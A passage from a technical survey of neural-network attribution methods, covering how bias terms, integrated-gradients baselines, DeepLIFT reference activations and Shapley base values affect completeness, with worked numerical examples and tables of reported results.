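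*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents ALTI-Logit, a method that divides a layer's value bias among the tokens but keeps the attention output bias separate. Each token's share includes the value bias multiplied by the attention the token receives. Suppose a head's value bias adds 0.9 to a logit. A token with 70% of the head's attention is credited with 0.63. If that attention moves to another token, the 0.63 moves with it, but the bias still adds 0.9 in total. Folding the value bias into the output bias would remove it from every token's share without changing the model's output.

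Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences whose grammar identifies the word that should decide the prediction, such as the subject that determines a verb's form. ALTI-Logit ranked these words higher than gradient and deletion methods did. The test measures only token rankings, so it cannot detect a missing constant, and it does not show whether this treatment of biases is better than another.

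Contextual decomposition can credit a group of features as a unit by separating the group's contribution from that of everything else. It needs a similar rule for biases because a bias belongs to neither part.

### How large the bias terms are

Grabska-Barwińska measured how much image classifiers depend on their biases by setting every bias to zero in over 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the networks stopped working, except the six that did not use batch normalization, which included AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Five of the six lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

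Even in these six, removing the biases left class scores close to the original scores multiplied by a number below 1. The ranking of the classes hardly changed, but the networks became less confident. An attribution that left out the biases could therefore rank the classes correctly and still add up to much less than the original score.

Setting biases to zero measures something different from Σ b·∂f/∂b, because it also changes which neurons are active. Grabska-Barwińska measured the second quantity too, by stopping the backward pass at different layers. For any layer with activations h,

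f = Σ h·∂f/∂h + Σ b·∂f/∂b, over the biases in later layers

In ResNet-50, a network with batch normalization, the score for a picture of a gazelle was 18.3. At many layers the activations' total contribution was negative, so the biases after each of those layers must have contributed more than the whole score.

The total can be negative even if the activations are not evidence against the gazelle. For example, a network can copy a value of 3 by computing 10 − ReLU(10 − 3). The hidden neuron's activation is 7, so it contributes −7, and the bias after it contributes 10. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that arrangements like this explain why large regions of the heatmaps changed sign from layer to layer.

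She then reduced the biases to zero in small steps while fine-tuning the network to match its original outputs. VGG-16 recovered all of its original performance, and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99%. In the new ResNet-50, the activations at every layer summed to the gazelle score, which was now 20.2. The task did not require biases, even though those in the original network had been large and essential to it.

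### Whether including biases improves explanations

In Srinivas and Fleuret's tests, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed VGG-16's output less than blacking out those that other methods ranked lowest. When they removed each method's highest-ranked pixels from a dataset and retrained a classifier, accuracy fell most with FullGrad's. These results show that the heatmaps locate useful pixels, but FullGrad differs from gradient times input both by including biases and by combining maps from many layers.

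Grabska-Barwińska compared heatmaps from a layer's biases with heatmaps from the same layer's activations in VGG-16. To test them, she removed pixels, starting with the least important, until the predicted class changed, and used heatmaps of other images as a control. The activations gave the better heatmap at every layer. Adding the activation heatmaps of only the top three layers beat FullGrad, although her version of FullGrad combined the biases by layer and not by channel. She concluded that FullGrad succeeds because it draws on many layers.

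Her results for networks without biases suggest the same conclusion. The signed heatmaps of ResNet-50 became more accurate once the sums were complete, but heatmaps of absolute values improved little, and the best explanation she could get did not improve.

For a further comparison, Ruiz and colleagues started with a blurred image, restored its pixels in order of attribution and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. A higher average is better.

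| Dataset and network | Gradient times input | FullGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

FullGrad beat gradient times input in three of the four cases. Grad-CAM beat FullGrad in all four, although it uses the activations of one late layer and no bias terms. These results support using information from inside the network, but not the inclusion of biases for their own sake. All these tests concern which pixels matter most. An analyst who wants to know how much of a score the pixels explain still needs the bias terms.

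### Networks built without biases

If the biases cause problems, one can train the network without them. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers this way and measured how often the correct class was among the top five predictions. They also compared gradient times input with integrated gradients from a baseline of zero.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy, with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
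| Top-5 accuracy, without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Difference between the two attributions, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Difference between the two attributions, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, and the two attribution methods became practically identical. They agree because multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number doesn't change the gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from zero to the input, and here the gradient is the same all along that line. The small remaining differences come from approximating the average numerically.

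The main benefit is speed, because gradient times input needs only one gradient calculation, while integrated gradients needed about 128 to converge. The speed matters most when attributions are used during training, for example to penalize a network for relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that for ResNet-50 their method makes such training about 130 times faster than a comparable method that uses 32 reference inputs.

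On AlexNet, integrated gradients scored somewhat higher on all four quality measures for the version with biases than either method did for the version without them. The two versions are different networks, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that removing biases makes a network easier to explain accurately.

Removing biases also imposes constraints that may not suit every task. The network must output zero when its input is zero, and features close to zero tend to receive small contributions whether or not they matter. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend first testing how removing biases affects a particular model. Removing them can also help when image contrast changes. Lowering an image's contrast by multiplying its normalized pixel values by a constant sharply reduced the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy but did not affect that of the version without biases.

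B-cos networks also permit an exact sum. They multiply each neuron's linear output by a power of the cosine between its input and its weights, which favors weights that align with the input. For example, with weights (1, 0), input (3, 4) and a power of 1, the linear output is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the result is 1.8.

The usual explanation of such a network treats the cosine as a constant and attributes 1.8 to the first input and 0 to the second. Gradient times input also sums to 1.8, but attributes 2.95 to the first and −1.15 to the second, because increasing the second input lowers the cosine. So even without biases, the analyst still has to decide whether to hold a shared factor fixed.

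### Normalization layers on the way back

Removing the biases does not make gradient times input complete in a transformer. The derivation at the start of this section needs the output to double when the input doubles. If multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by k to the power p, the same differentiation gives

∇f(x)·x = p·f(x)

| Operation | Effect of doubling its input | Gradient times input sums to |
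|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or ReLU, without biases | output doubles | the output |
| Product of two linear branches | output quadruples | twice the output |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm, without a shift | none | zero |

The last row describes the same cancellation that the two-vector example showed at the final normalization. A transformer has normalization layers throughout, so the problem recurs as credit is passed back to the input. Batch normalization doesn't cause it because its scale is fixed.

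*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) changes the gradient so that each operation passes back the right total credit, but leaves the network's outputs the same. In the backward pass, it treats the normalization scale as a constant, as direct logit attribution does. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so credit flows only through the value vectors. For GELU, it treats the factor that multiplies z as a constant, which gives the same line through the origin as *DecompX*. Where two branches multiply each other, as in the SwiGLU layers of many recent models, it halves the gradient of each branch.

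For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), gradient times input gives each input 1, for a total of 2. Halving these attributions gives each input one half, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0).

AttnLRP passes each entry's relevance through a normalization layer unchanged. Holding the scale fixed has the same effect in RMSNorm, because the layer divides the entry by the scale on the forward pass and the gradient by the same scale on the backward pass, so the product of entry and gradient is the same before and after the layer.

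Mehri and colleagues checked the sums on seven vision transformers with 100 images. They measured the average distance between the contributions' total and the model's output:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 6.2 |
| Gradient times input | 8.3 |
| Full gradient, ordinary backward pass | 11.0 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 |
| *DecompX*, biases dropped | 199.1 |
| Full gradient with LibraGrad | 0.0 |

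Adding the explicit bias terms to gradient times input increased the average error from 8.3 to 11.0, so adding biases does not fix the error while the normalization layers still distort the gradient. Integrated gradients should be complete in theory, but 50 steps were too few to approximate its average gradient accurately. The average error for *DecompX* comes mainly from three models, with errors of 199 to 911, while the other four had errors below 17. Dropped biases are one possible cause, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

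An exact sum could still rank the parts of an image badly, so Mehri and colleagues also tested the rankings. They covered image parts from the most important downward and measured the damage to the model's accuracy. The method under test was FullGrad+, which combines maps from the biases and from the activations of every layer. On one model, EVA2-S, they then undid LibraGrad's changes one at a time:

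| Version | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| All changes | 74.1 |
| Without the change to activation functions | 74.0 |
| Without bias terms | 73.9 |
| Without the change to products of branches | 69.8 |
| Without the change to attention | 68.0 |
| Without the change to LayerNorm | 55.3 |
| Ordinary FullGrad+ | 50.9 |

Dropping the biases lowered the score by 0.2 points, while restoring the ordinary LayerNorm gradient lowered it by almost 19. The treatment of normalization therefore mattered far more than that of biases for ranking parts of an image. The normalization effect is larger than the one Trędowicz and colleagues found when comparing ways of handling the scale in video classifiers, but they varied only the direction at the final normalization, whereas LibraGrad changes every normalization layer.

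The altered gradient improves the ranking, but as with the frozen scale in the two-vector example, it no longer gives the network's true sensitivity to its input.

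## The baseline in integrated gradients

Gradient times input uses the network's gradient at a single point, so it needs bias terms to account for the output. Integrated gradients adds a second point, the baseline, and accumulates gradients along a path from there to the actual input. The contributions sum to the change in output between the two points, whatever biases the network contains. They don't explain the output at the baseline, and the choice of baseline affects both that output and the individual contributions.

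### The formula and its sum

Let F be the network's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The contribution of input i is

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂F/∂xi(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α going from 0 to 1

As α increases from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x.

The proof of completeness treats the output along this line as a function of α alone:

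g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

By the chain rule, its derivative is

g′(α) = Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂F/∂xi

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the contributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0). Therefore

Σ IGi = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof requires the output to change continuously. If F jumps from 0 to 1 when x passes 0.5, its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so x gets a contribution of zero even though the output changes by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet this requirement. When a system turns a score into a yes-or-no decision, the decision changes discontinuously, so an analyst should attribute the score instead.

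### What the sum leaves out

Adding a constant to the output changes F(x) and F(x′) by the same amount and leaves every gradient unchanged, so an output bias does not affect any input's attribution.

Biases inside the network do not cancel in this way, because they determine where the ReLUs switch on along the line. For example, with a baseline of 0, the input's share for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 at x = 2. If the inner bias rises from 1 to 3, the function becomes 1 − ReLU(3 − x) and the share becomes 2.

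With a baseline of zero, the remainder F(0) is the output that the biases produce by themselves, so it is zero in a bias-free ReLU network. It usually differs from the bias total in the full-gradient identity, which measures the biases' effect at x. For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the bias total is 1, but F(0) is 0.

The factor xi − x′i also gives a share of zero to any input that equals its baseline value, however much that input matters. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk, although such a level would be fatal. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale".

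A baseline is meant to represent missing information, so if the baseline is black, a black pixel should receive zero attribution. But black can represent missing information in one image and part of the object in another.

### Baselines with an output near zero

Percentages of the score are easy to interpret if the output at the baseline is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. In one of their examples, a network predicted whether a molecule was active against a target, and pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score. If the baseline had accounted for half the score, the same 46% would have been nearly all of the change the method explained.

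Besides a near-zero output, Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal, as with a black image in object recognition. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". Using that image as the baseline would mix properties of the microscope picture into the explanation of an "elephant" prediction.

For some models, no baseline meets the first condition. The two probabilities from a two-class classifier add up to 1, so at any baseline at least one class has a probability of 0.5 or more. A model that sets insurance premiums may never output zero. Suppose it charges a reference customer 400 and another customer 520. The contributions sum to 120 and explain why the second customer pays more than the reference customer, but the other 400 needs a separate explanation.

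In such cases, it is better to keep a meaningful baseline and report F(x′) than to search for an input whose output is zero. This applies especially to logits, whose zero point is arbitrary, so a logit of zero at the baseline does not show that the model is neutral there.

### Shifting the input scale

Like gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives different shares for 2x + 3 when a programmer shifts the stored inputs. If the program stores u = x + 1, the function becomes 2u + 1, so the bias falls from 3 to 1. The case x = 1 becomes u = 2.

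| Stored input | Baseline | Contribution | Remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | x′ = 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| u = 2 | u′ = 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| u = 2 | u′ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The first two rows describe the same computation but give different results because u′ = 0 corresponds to x′ = −1, a different reference case. Shifting the baseline along with the input makes the results match, so the difference comes from the baseline and not from the integration. The match does not establish that x′ = 0 was the right reference, because both programmers would also agree if they used x′ = −1, with a contribution of 4 and a remainder of 1.

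Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this on a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. They lowered every pixel value by 1, so that the values ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced a different heatmap, because an input of zeros was black before the shift and white after it. When they instead defined the baseline as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, the two heatmaps matched.

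That rule also failed when the shift varied across the image. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every input and again adjusted the biases. With either baseline, the explanation of a digit then showed a cat. This shift turns the original black image into one that contains the cat, so a uniform image no longer represents it. Adding the cat to the baseline too would have left the heatmap unchanged, because x − x′ and every gradient along the line between them would have stayed the same.

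Kindermans and colleagues conclude that such shifts should not affect attribution methods. Their experiment is strong evidence against choosing a baseline by its stored numbers, but weaker evidence against integrated gradients, because a baseline defined by what it depicts would pass the test. The cat is contrived, but similar shifts are common. Many image programs subtract the average colour from every pixel, so an all-zero input is grey in those programs and black in others. A person might notice a stray cat in an image, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion in a language or audio model would be much harder to spot.

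### Baselines for images

Each common baseline for images represents a different idea of missing information.

| Baseline | What is missing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | light | black pixels get no credit |
| Mean image | any difference from the average | pixels with the average colour get no credit |
| Blurred copy | fine detail | smooth areas get little credit |
| Random noise | structure | pixels that match the noise by chance get no credit |
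| Farthest possible image | no clear meaning | it contains much information about the original |
| Another training image | the content of this image | the two images may have nothing in common |
| Counterfactual image | the feature of interest | it requires a model to generate it |

The farthest possible image sets each pixel as far from the input as the valid range allows, so every pixel differs from its baseline value. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this solves the problem of ignored colours but no longer represents an absence of information. The blurred copy represents absence more intuitively, but it biases attributions towards edges and texture, because blurring hardly changes pixels in smooth areas.

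The attributions depend on the path from the baseline to the input as well as on the baseline itself. Halfway along a straight line, the image is a dim version of the picture if the baseline is black, or two pictures superimposed if the baseline is another training image. Gradients at these intermediate images affect the attributions even though the network may not have been trained on anything like them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, argue that the straight line also accumulates noisy gradients, because it introduces fine detail as quickly as coarse structure. Their path adds the coarse structure first, which changes the individual attributions but not their sum.

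### Averaging over baselines

An analyst can compute the attribution for many baselines and average the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, by Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), calls this expected gradients when the baselines come from the training data:

EGi = average of IGi(x, x′) over baselines x′

Each term sums to F(x) − F(x′), so the averages satisfy

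Σ EGi = F(x) − average of F(x′)

The remainder is now the average output over the baselines. For a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, the average probability of any one class should be about 0.001, so the contributions nearly sum to the predicted probability. With two equally common classes, the average is about 0.5, so a large remainder is unavoidable.

The average output generally differs from the output at the average input, so averaging contributions over several baselines can give a different result from using their mean as the baseline. For F = x² at x = 0, baselines of −1 and 1 each give a contribution of 0 − 1 = −1, so the averaged contribution is −1 and the remainder is 1. The mean baseline is 0, so its contribution and remainder are both 0. Averaging over baselines therefore shows that the output is unusually low at this input, while using the mean baseline does not.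 For a linear function, the two approaches give the same result, so an input at its mean still gets a contribution of 0.

Averaging over baselines also changes which difference the contributions account for. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains why two runs of a financial forecast differ. Suppose the first run predicts losses of 100 and the second predicts 130. With the first run's inputs as the baseline, the contributions sum to 30, the difference between the two runs. If the analyst instead averages over many plausible reference inputs whose forecasts average 90, the contributions sum to 40, the difference between the second run and that average.

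The analyst still has to choose which baselines to average over. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss baselines made by adding Gaussian noise to the input x. If the noise is weak, the output at these baselines is close to F(x), so the contributions sum to almost zero and the remainder is nearly the whole output. Such an average describes the network's behaviour near x and does not explain how the output arose from an absence of information.

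Knowledge of the subject can help in choosing a baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. *FRInGe* defines its own reference by the prediction instead of the input, using the most uncertain prediction possible, which for a classifier with n classes gives each class a probability of 1/n.

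### Experiments that change only the baseline

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the baseline can matter when the classifier and the attribution method stay the same. The study used chest X-rays, brain scans and manometry recordings, which show pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing. In manometry, a lack of pressure can indicate disease. A zero baseline then nearly matches the diseased region and suppresses its attribution.

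Geiger and colleagues argue that a medical baseline should give a neutral output, be a plausible medical image and stay close to the patient's own image. They therefore trained two kinds of generative model, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a diffusion model, to produce a healthy version of each image. The table gives the percentage of attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased, so lower is better.

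| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| All ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Average over 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, VAE | 72% | 88% | 61% |

No conventional baseline did best on all three datasets. A baseline of zeros beat the blurred copy by 16 percentage points on brain scans but lost to it by 5 points on chest X-rays. The healthy versions did best overall, although the blurred copy slightly beat the VAE on chest X-rays. Even with these baselines, most of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

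Healthy images from other patients did not work as well as baselines. Averaging over 50 of them left 82%, 92% and 74% outside the region, so most of the benefit came from matching the baseline to the individual patient.

Part of this benefit follows from the formula. If the generative model changes only the diseased region, the healthy version equals the input everywhere else, so all other pixels get a share of zero. The classifier's gradients also contribute. When Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the image and its healthy version as the heatmap, 87% to 97% of it fell outside the diseased region. Weighting the differences by the gradients made the heatmaps much more focused.

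Geiger and colleagues also prove an upper bound on attribution error that shrinks as the baseline gets closer to a perfect healthy version. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error in any particular case, but in a synthetic dataset where they knew the perfect version, the attributions did get gradually worse as the baseline moved away from it.

Overlap with a marked region shows whether a heatmap agrees with medical knowledge, but the classifier may use other parts of the image. Geiger and colleagues tested this by keeping only the attributions inside the marked region and removing the pixels those attributions highlighted. If the classifier relied on that region, its confidence should have fallen quickly, but this did not happen on any dataset. Either the classifier relied on other areas, or the altered images were too unusual for a fair test. If it relied on other areas, a heatmap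 confined to the diseased region would be misleading.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a modified version of the method on image classifiers, and by some measures the baseline mattered less there. The deletion score measures how quickly confidence falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and lower is better. On one classifier, it ranged only from 0.537 to 0.538 across five single-colour baselines and was 0.564 with a blurred baseline. But on another classifier, a measure of instability rose from 1.07 with a baseline of zeros to 2.74 with the mean colour. The modification may partly explain the small differences in deletion scores, so they do not show that the baseline is unimportant in the standard method.

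Deletion scores also need a baseline, because the test has to replace the pixels it removes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the methods' ranking depended strongly on the replacement. We can see why in a linear model, where replacing input i with a value ri lowers the output by wi(xi − ri), which is exactly what integrated gradients gives that input with baseline r. A test that replaces pixels with black therefore favours a black baseline. The same is probably true to some extent of deep networks, so a good deletion score is weak evidence for a baseline that matches the test's replacement.

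### Baselines for text

For text, the method usually computes a contribution for each entry of a token's embedding and adds these up to get the token's contribution. The baseline replaces the embeddings with zeros, an average embedding, or the embedding of a special token, such as a padding or mask token. Padding tokens bring short texts up to a fixed length, and mask tokens mark words that a model has to fill in during training.

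For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They acknowledge that these are not valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In their translation example, they kept the start and end markers of the sentence in the baseline. The markers therefore received an attribution of exactly zero, and the unattributed remainder was the output for a sentence containing only markers.

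Others doubt that zeros are neutral. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in attributions from integrated gradients and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) makes a similar argument against using padding tokens as the baseline. Their embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to a word with a specific meaning. A mask token replaces many different words during training, so its embedding should ideally be no closer to one word than to another.

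*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output for inputs made up entirely of mask or padding tokens:

| Input | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask baseline leaves almost no remainder for texts of 25 tokens or more. For very short texts it is hardly better than padding, so checking the baseline output at one length does not establish that it holds at another.

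A small remainder also doesn't guarantee the best explanation. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tested how much a text classifier's output depended on the highest-ranked words. Zero, mean and padding baselines did about equally well, and slightly better than mask. The study preferred zeros, which also did better than mask in a comparison of outputs at the baselines. The best baseline for text therefore seems to depend on the model and the test.

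Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it, and they usually have no trained mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) could use mask tokens because its model had seen them throughout training. It notes that autoregressive models have no comparable baseline because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. An analyst can still compute an exact sum for such a model, but has less reason to think F(x′) is the output for "no text".

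### DeepLIFT's reference activations

DeepLIFT also explains the difference F(x) − F(x′), but it passes credit backward through the layers instead of integrating gradients along a line. It first runs the baseline through the network and records a reference value for every neuron. It then runs the actual input and divides each neuron's change from its reference value among the neurons that feed into it. A neuron's bias is the same in both runs, so it drops out of the change.

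At an activation function s, DeepLIFT's standard rule replaces the gradient with the average slope between the two runs:

(s(z) − s(z′)) / (z − z′)

Here z is the neuron's input in the actual run and z′ is its input in the baseline run. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) found that this usually approximates integrated gradients well and is much faster to compute.

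Attributions can fail to sum to the change in output when a network multiplies two values that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 3 at the input (2, 3). In their formulation, DeepLIFT attributes 3 to each input, for a total of 6. Integrated gradients attributes 2.25 to x1 and 0.75 to x2, which sum to 3. Gates in recurrent networks and attention in transformers also multiply values in this way.

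DeepLIFT's shares can also differ between two networks that compute the same function, because the reference values depend on how each network is built. Integrated gradients uses only the gradients of the whole function, so for a given baseline it gives both networks the same shares.

### Error from a finite number of steps

A computer cannot usually evaluate the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at m points along the line. The contributions then miss their target slightly, which adds a numerical error to the remainder:

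F(x) − Σ IGi = F(x′) + numerical error

Take F = x² + 3 at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output is 4 and F(x′) is 3, so the exact contribution is 1. With the formula that Sundararajan and colleagues use, which evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, the results are:

| Steps | Contribution | F(x′) | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 3 | −0.01 |

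More steps shrink the error but have no effect on F(x′), which depends only on the baseline. Choosing better points can also reduce the error. In this example, evaluating the gradient at the midpoint of each step gives exactly 1 for any number of steps.

The usual way to measure the error is to compute

|Σ IGi − (F(x) − F(x′))|

and add steps if the result is large. This requires only one more run of the network, on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of its target, but used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest judging the error relative to the size of the output. Dividing by F(x) − F(x′) would make even a tiny error look huge when the two outputs are nearly equal.

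The number of steps needed depends on the baseline too. In the study of text classifiers, the mask baseline converged best, zeros were slightly worse, and padding and mean embeddings were the worst. The study used 300 steps. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) varies the baseline, the number of steps and the choice between logits and probabilities separately, and tests the eight resulting versions of integrated gradients.

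Expected gradients has an additional source of error because it usually samples both the baselines and the points along each line at random. Its contributions should sum to F(x) minus the average output over all possible baselines, but that average is also estimated. Anyone who checks the sum against only a few baselines can therefore mistake sampling error for the error caused by too few steps.

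A small total error does not prove that the individual shares are accurate. For F = x1² − x2² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the exact shares are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, which are twice the exact values but still sum to the correct total of zero. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the individual shares would reveal this error.

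## The base value in Shapley attributions

Shapley values require only the model's output when different sets of features are present, whereas integrated gradients uses gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The base value is the output assigned to the empty set of features. SHAP charts start from this number, and its definition affects every feature's attribution.

### The formula and its sum

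Shapley values come from a theory about dividing the winnings of a game among its players. In an attribution, the players are the components, numbered 1 to n. A coalition S is any subset of them, and N is the set of all n players. The value function v assigns a number to every coalition, usually the model's output when only the components in S are present. The Shapley value of player i is

φi = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

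where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i. The bracket is the change in value when i joins S. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore i's average effect on arrival, over all possible orders.

Take the order 1, 2, 3. The three effects are

[v({1}) − v(∅)] + [v({1,2}) − v({1})] + [v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2})]

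Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is v(N) − v(∅). Every order gives this total, and so does their average:

Σ φi = v(N) − v(∅)

Shapley values sum to the worth of the full coalition, v(N), a property game theorists call efficiency. Some alternatives, such as the Banzhaf value, lack this property. Shapley's theorem assumes that an empty coalition is worth zero, as Sarpong and Commey note. A model's output with no features present is rarely zero, so SHAP divides v(N) − v(∅) among the features and reports v(∅) separately as φ0.

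Raising v(∅) by an amount c, with all other coalition values unchanged, lowers every player's share by c/n. This is because v(∅) enters player i's share only in the orders where i arrives first, which are 1/n of the total. The ranking of the shares stays the same, but a small positive share can become negative.

In practice, a new baseline usually changes the other coalition values too. The function f = x1·x2 + 1 outputs 7 at the input (2, 3). Suppose an absent feature takes its baseline value:

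| Baseline | φ0 = v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With the baseline (1, 1), x1 contributes 3 − 2 = 1 if it is added first and 7 − 4 = 3 if it is added second, an average of 2. x2 contributes 2 or 4, an average of 3. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises φ0 by 1 and lowers x1's share by 1, but x2's share stays the same even though its baseline value also changed. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) leaves φ0 at 1 but changes both shares, so two charts can start from the same number even though they use different baselines.

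### A base value that has to be stipulated

In the two-vector example from the section on the final normalization, the Shapley shares were 0.8 for a and −0.2 for b, with v(∅) set to 0. The example doesn't determine v(∅), because the logit was an entry of the stream divided by the stream's length, which for an empty stream is 0 divided by 0. In a real normalization layer, a tiny constant in the denominator makes the result 0. This is a reasonable argument for choosing 0, but the constant is there to prevent numerical errors, not to represent a neutral logit. An analyst who instead chose 0.5, midway between the logits of a alone (1) and b alone (0), would get shares of 0.55 and −0.45, which again sum to v(N) − v(∅), now 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

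### Three ways to remove a feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to replace it with something. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three standard rules:

| Rule | v(S) |
|---|---|
| Single reference | the output with absent features set to fixed baseline values |
| Marginal (also called interventional) | the average output when absent features take their values from rows of a background dataset |
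| Conditional | the average output over cases that share the known values of the features in S |

Attributions under marginal removal are the average of the single-reference attributions over the background rows. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents a fast SHAP algorithm for tree models that uses this fact to compute the shares. If the background for the product example consists of the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), then φ0 is 1.5 and the shares are 2.5 and 3, each halfway between its values for the two baselines.

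The marginal and conditional rules have the same base value. With no feature known, both average the model's output over the data. They differ in the shares when features are correlated. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, give the example f = x1 + 3·x2 at (1, 1), where both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If their correlation is α, conditional removal gives shares of 1 + α and 3 − α. The table uses a correlation of 0.8:

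| Rule | φ0 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Single reference (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Under the conditional rule, learning that x1 is 1 also raises the expected value of x2 to 0.8, so x1 gets credit for what it reveals about x2. The rule can even credit a feature that the model ignores. For f = x1 with the same correlation, the conditional shares are 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2.

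The marginal rule has to combine values that may never occur together, such as an adult's height and a toddler's weight. The model's output for such a case may be meaningless, but it still enters the average. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) reject the usual assumption of uncorrelated features as untenable and develop two methods that account for the correlations. Their objection is strong if the aim is to learn about an outcome from the data. For an audit of which inputs a model uses, the marginal rule is safer, since it gives exactly zero to any feature the model ignores. The conditional rule is also harder to compute, because the analyst must estimate how the absent features depend on every possible set of known ones.

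Another variant draws each absent feature independently from its own distribution, which can also change φ0. With the background rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), independent draws also produce (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the average output of the product example falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

### How much the background data matter

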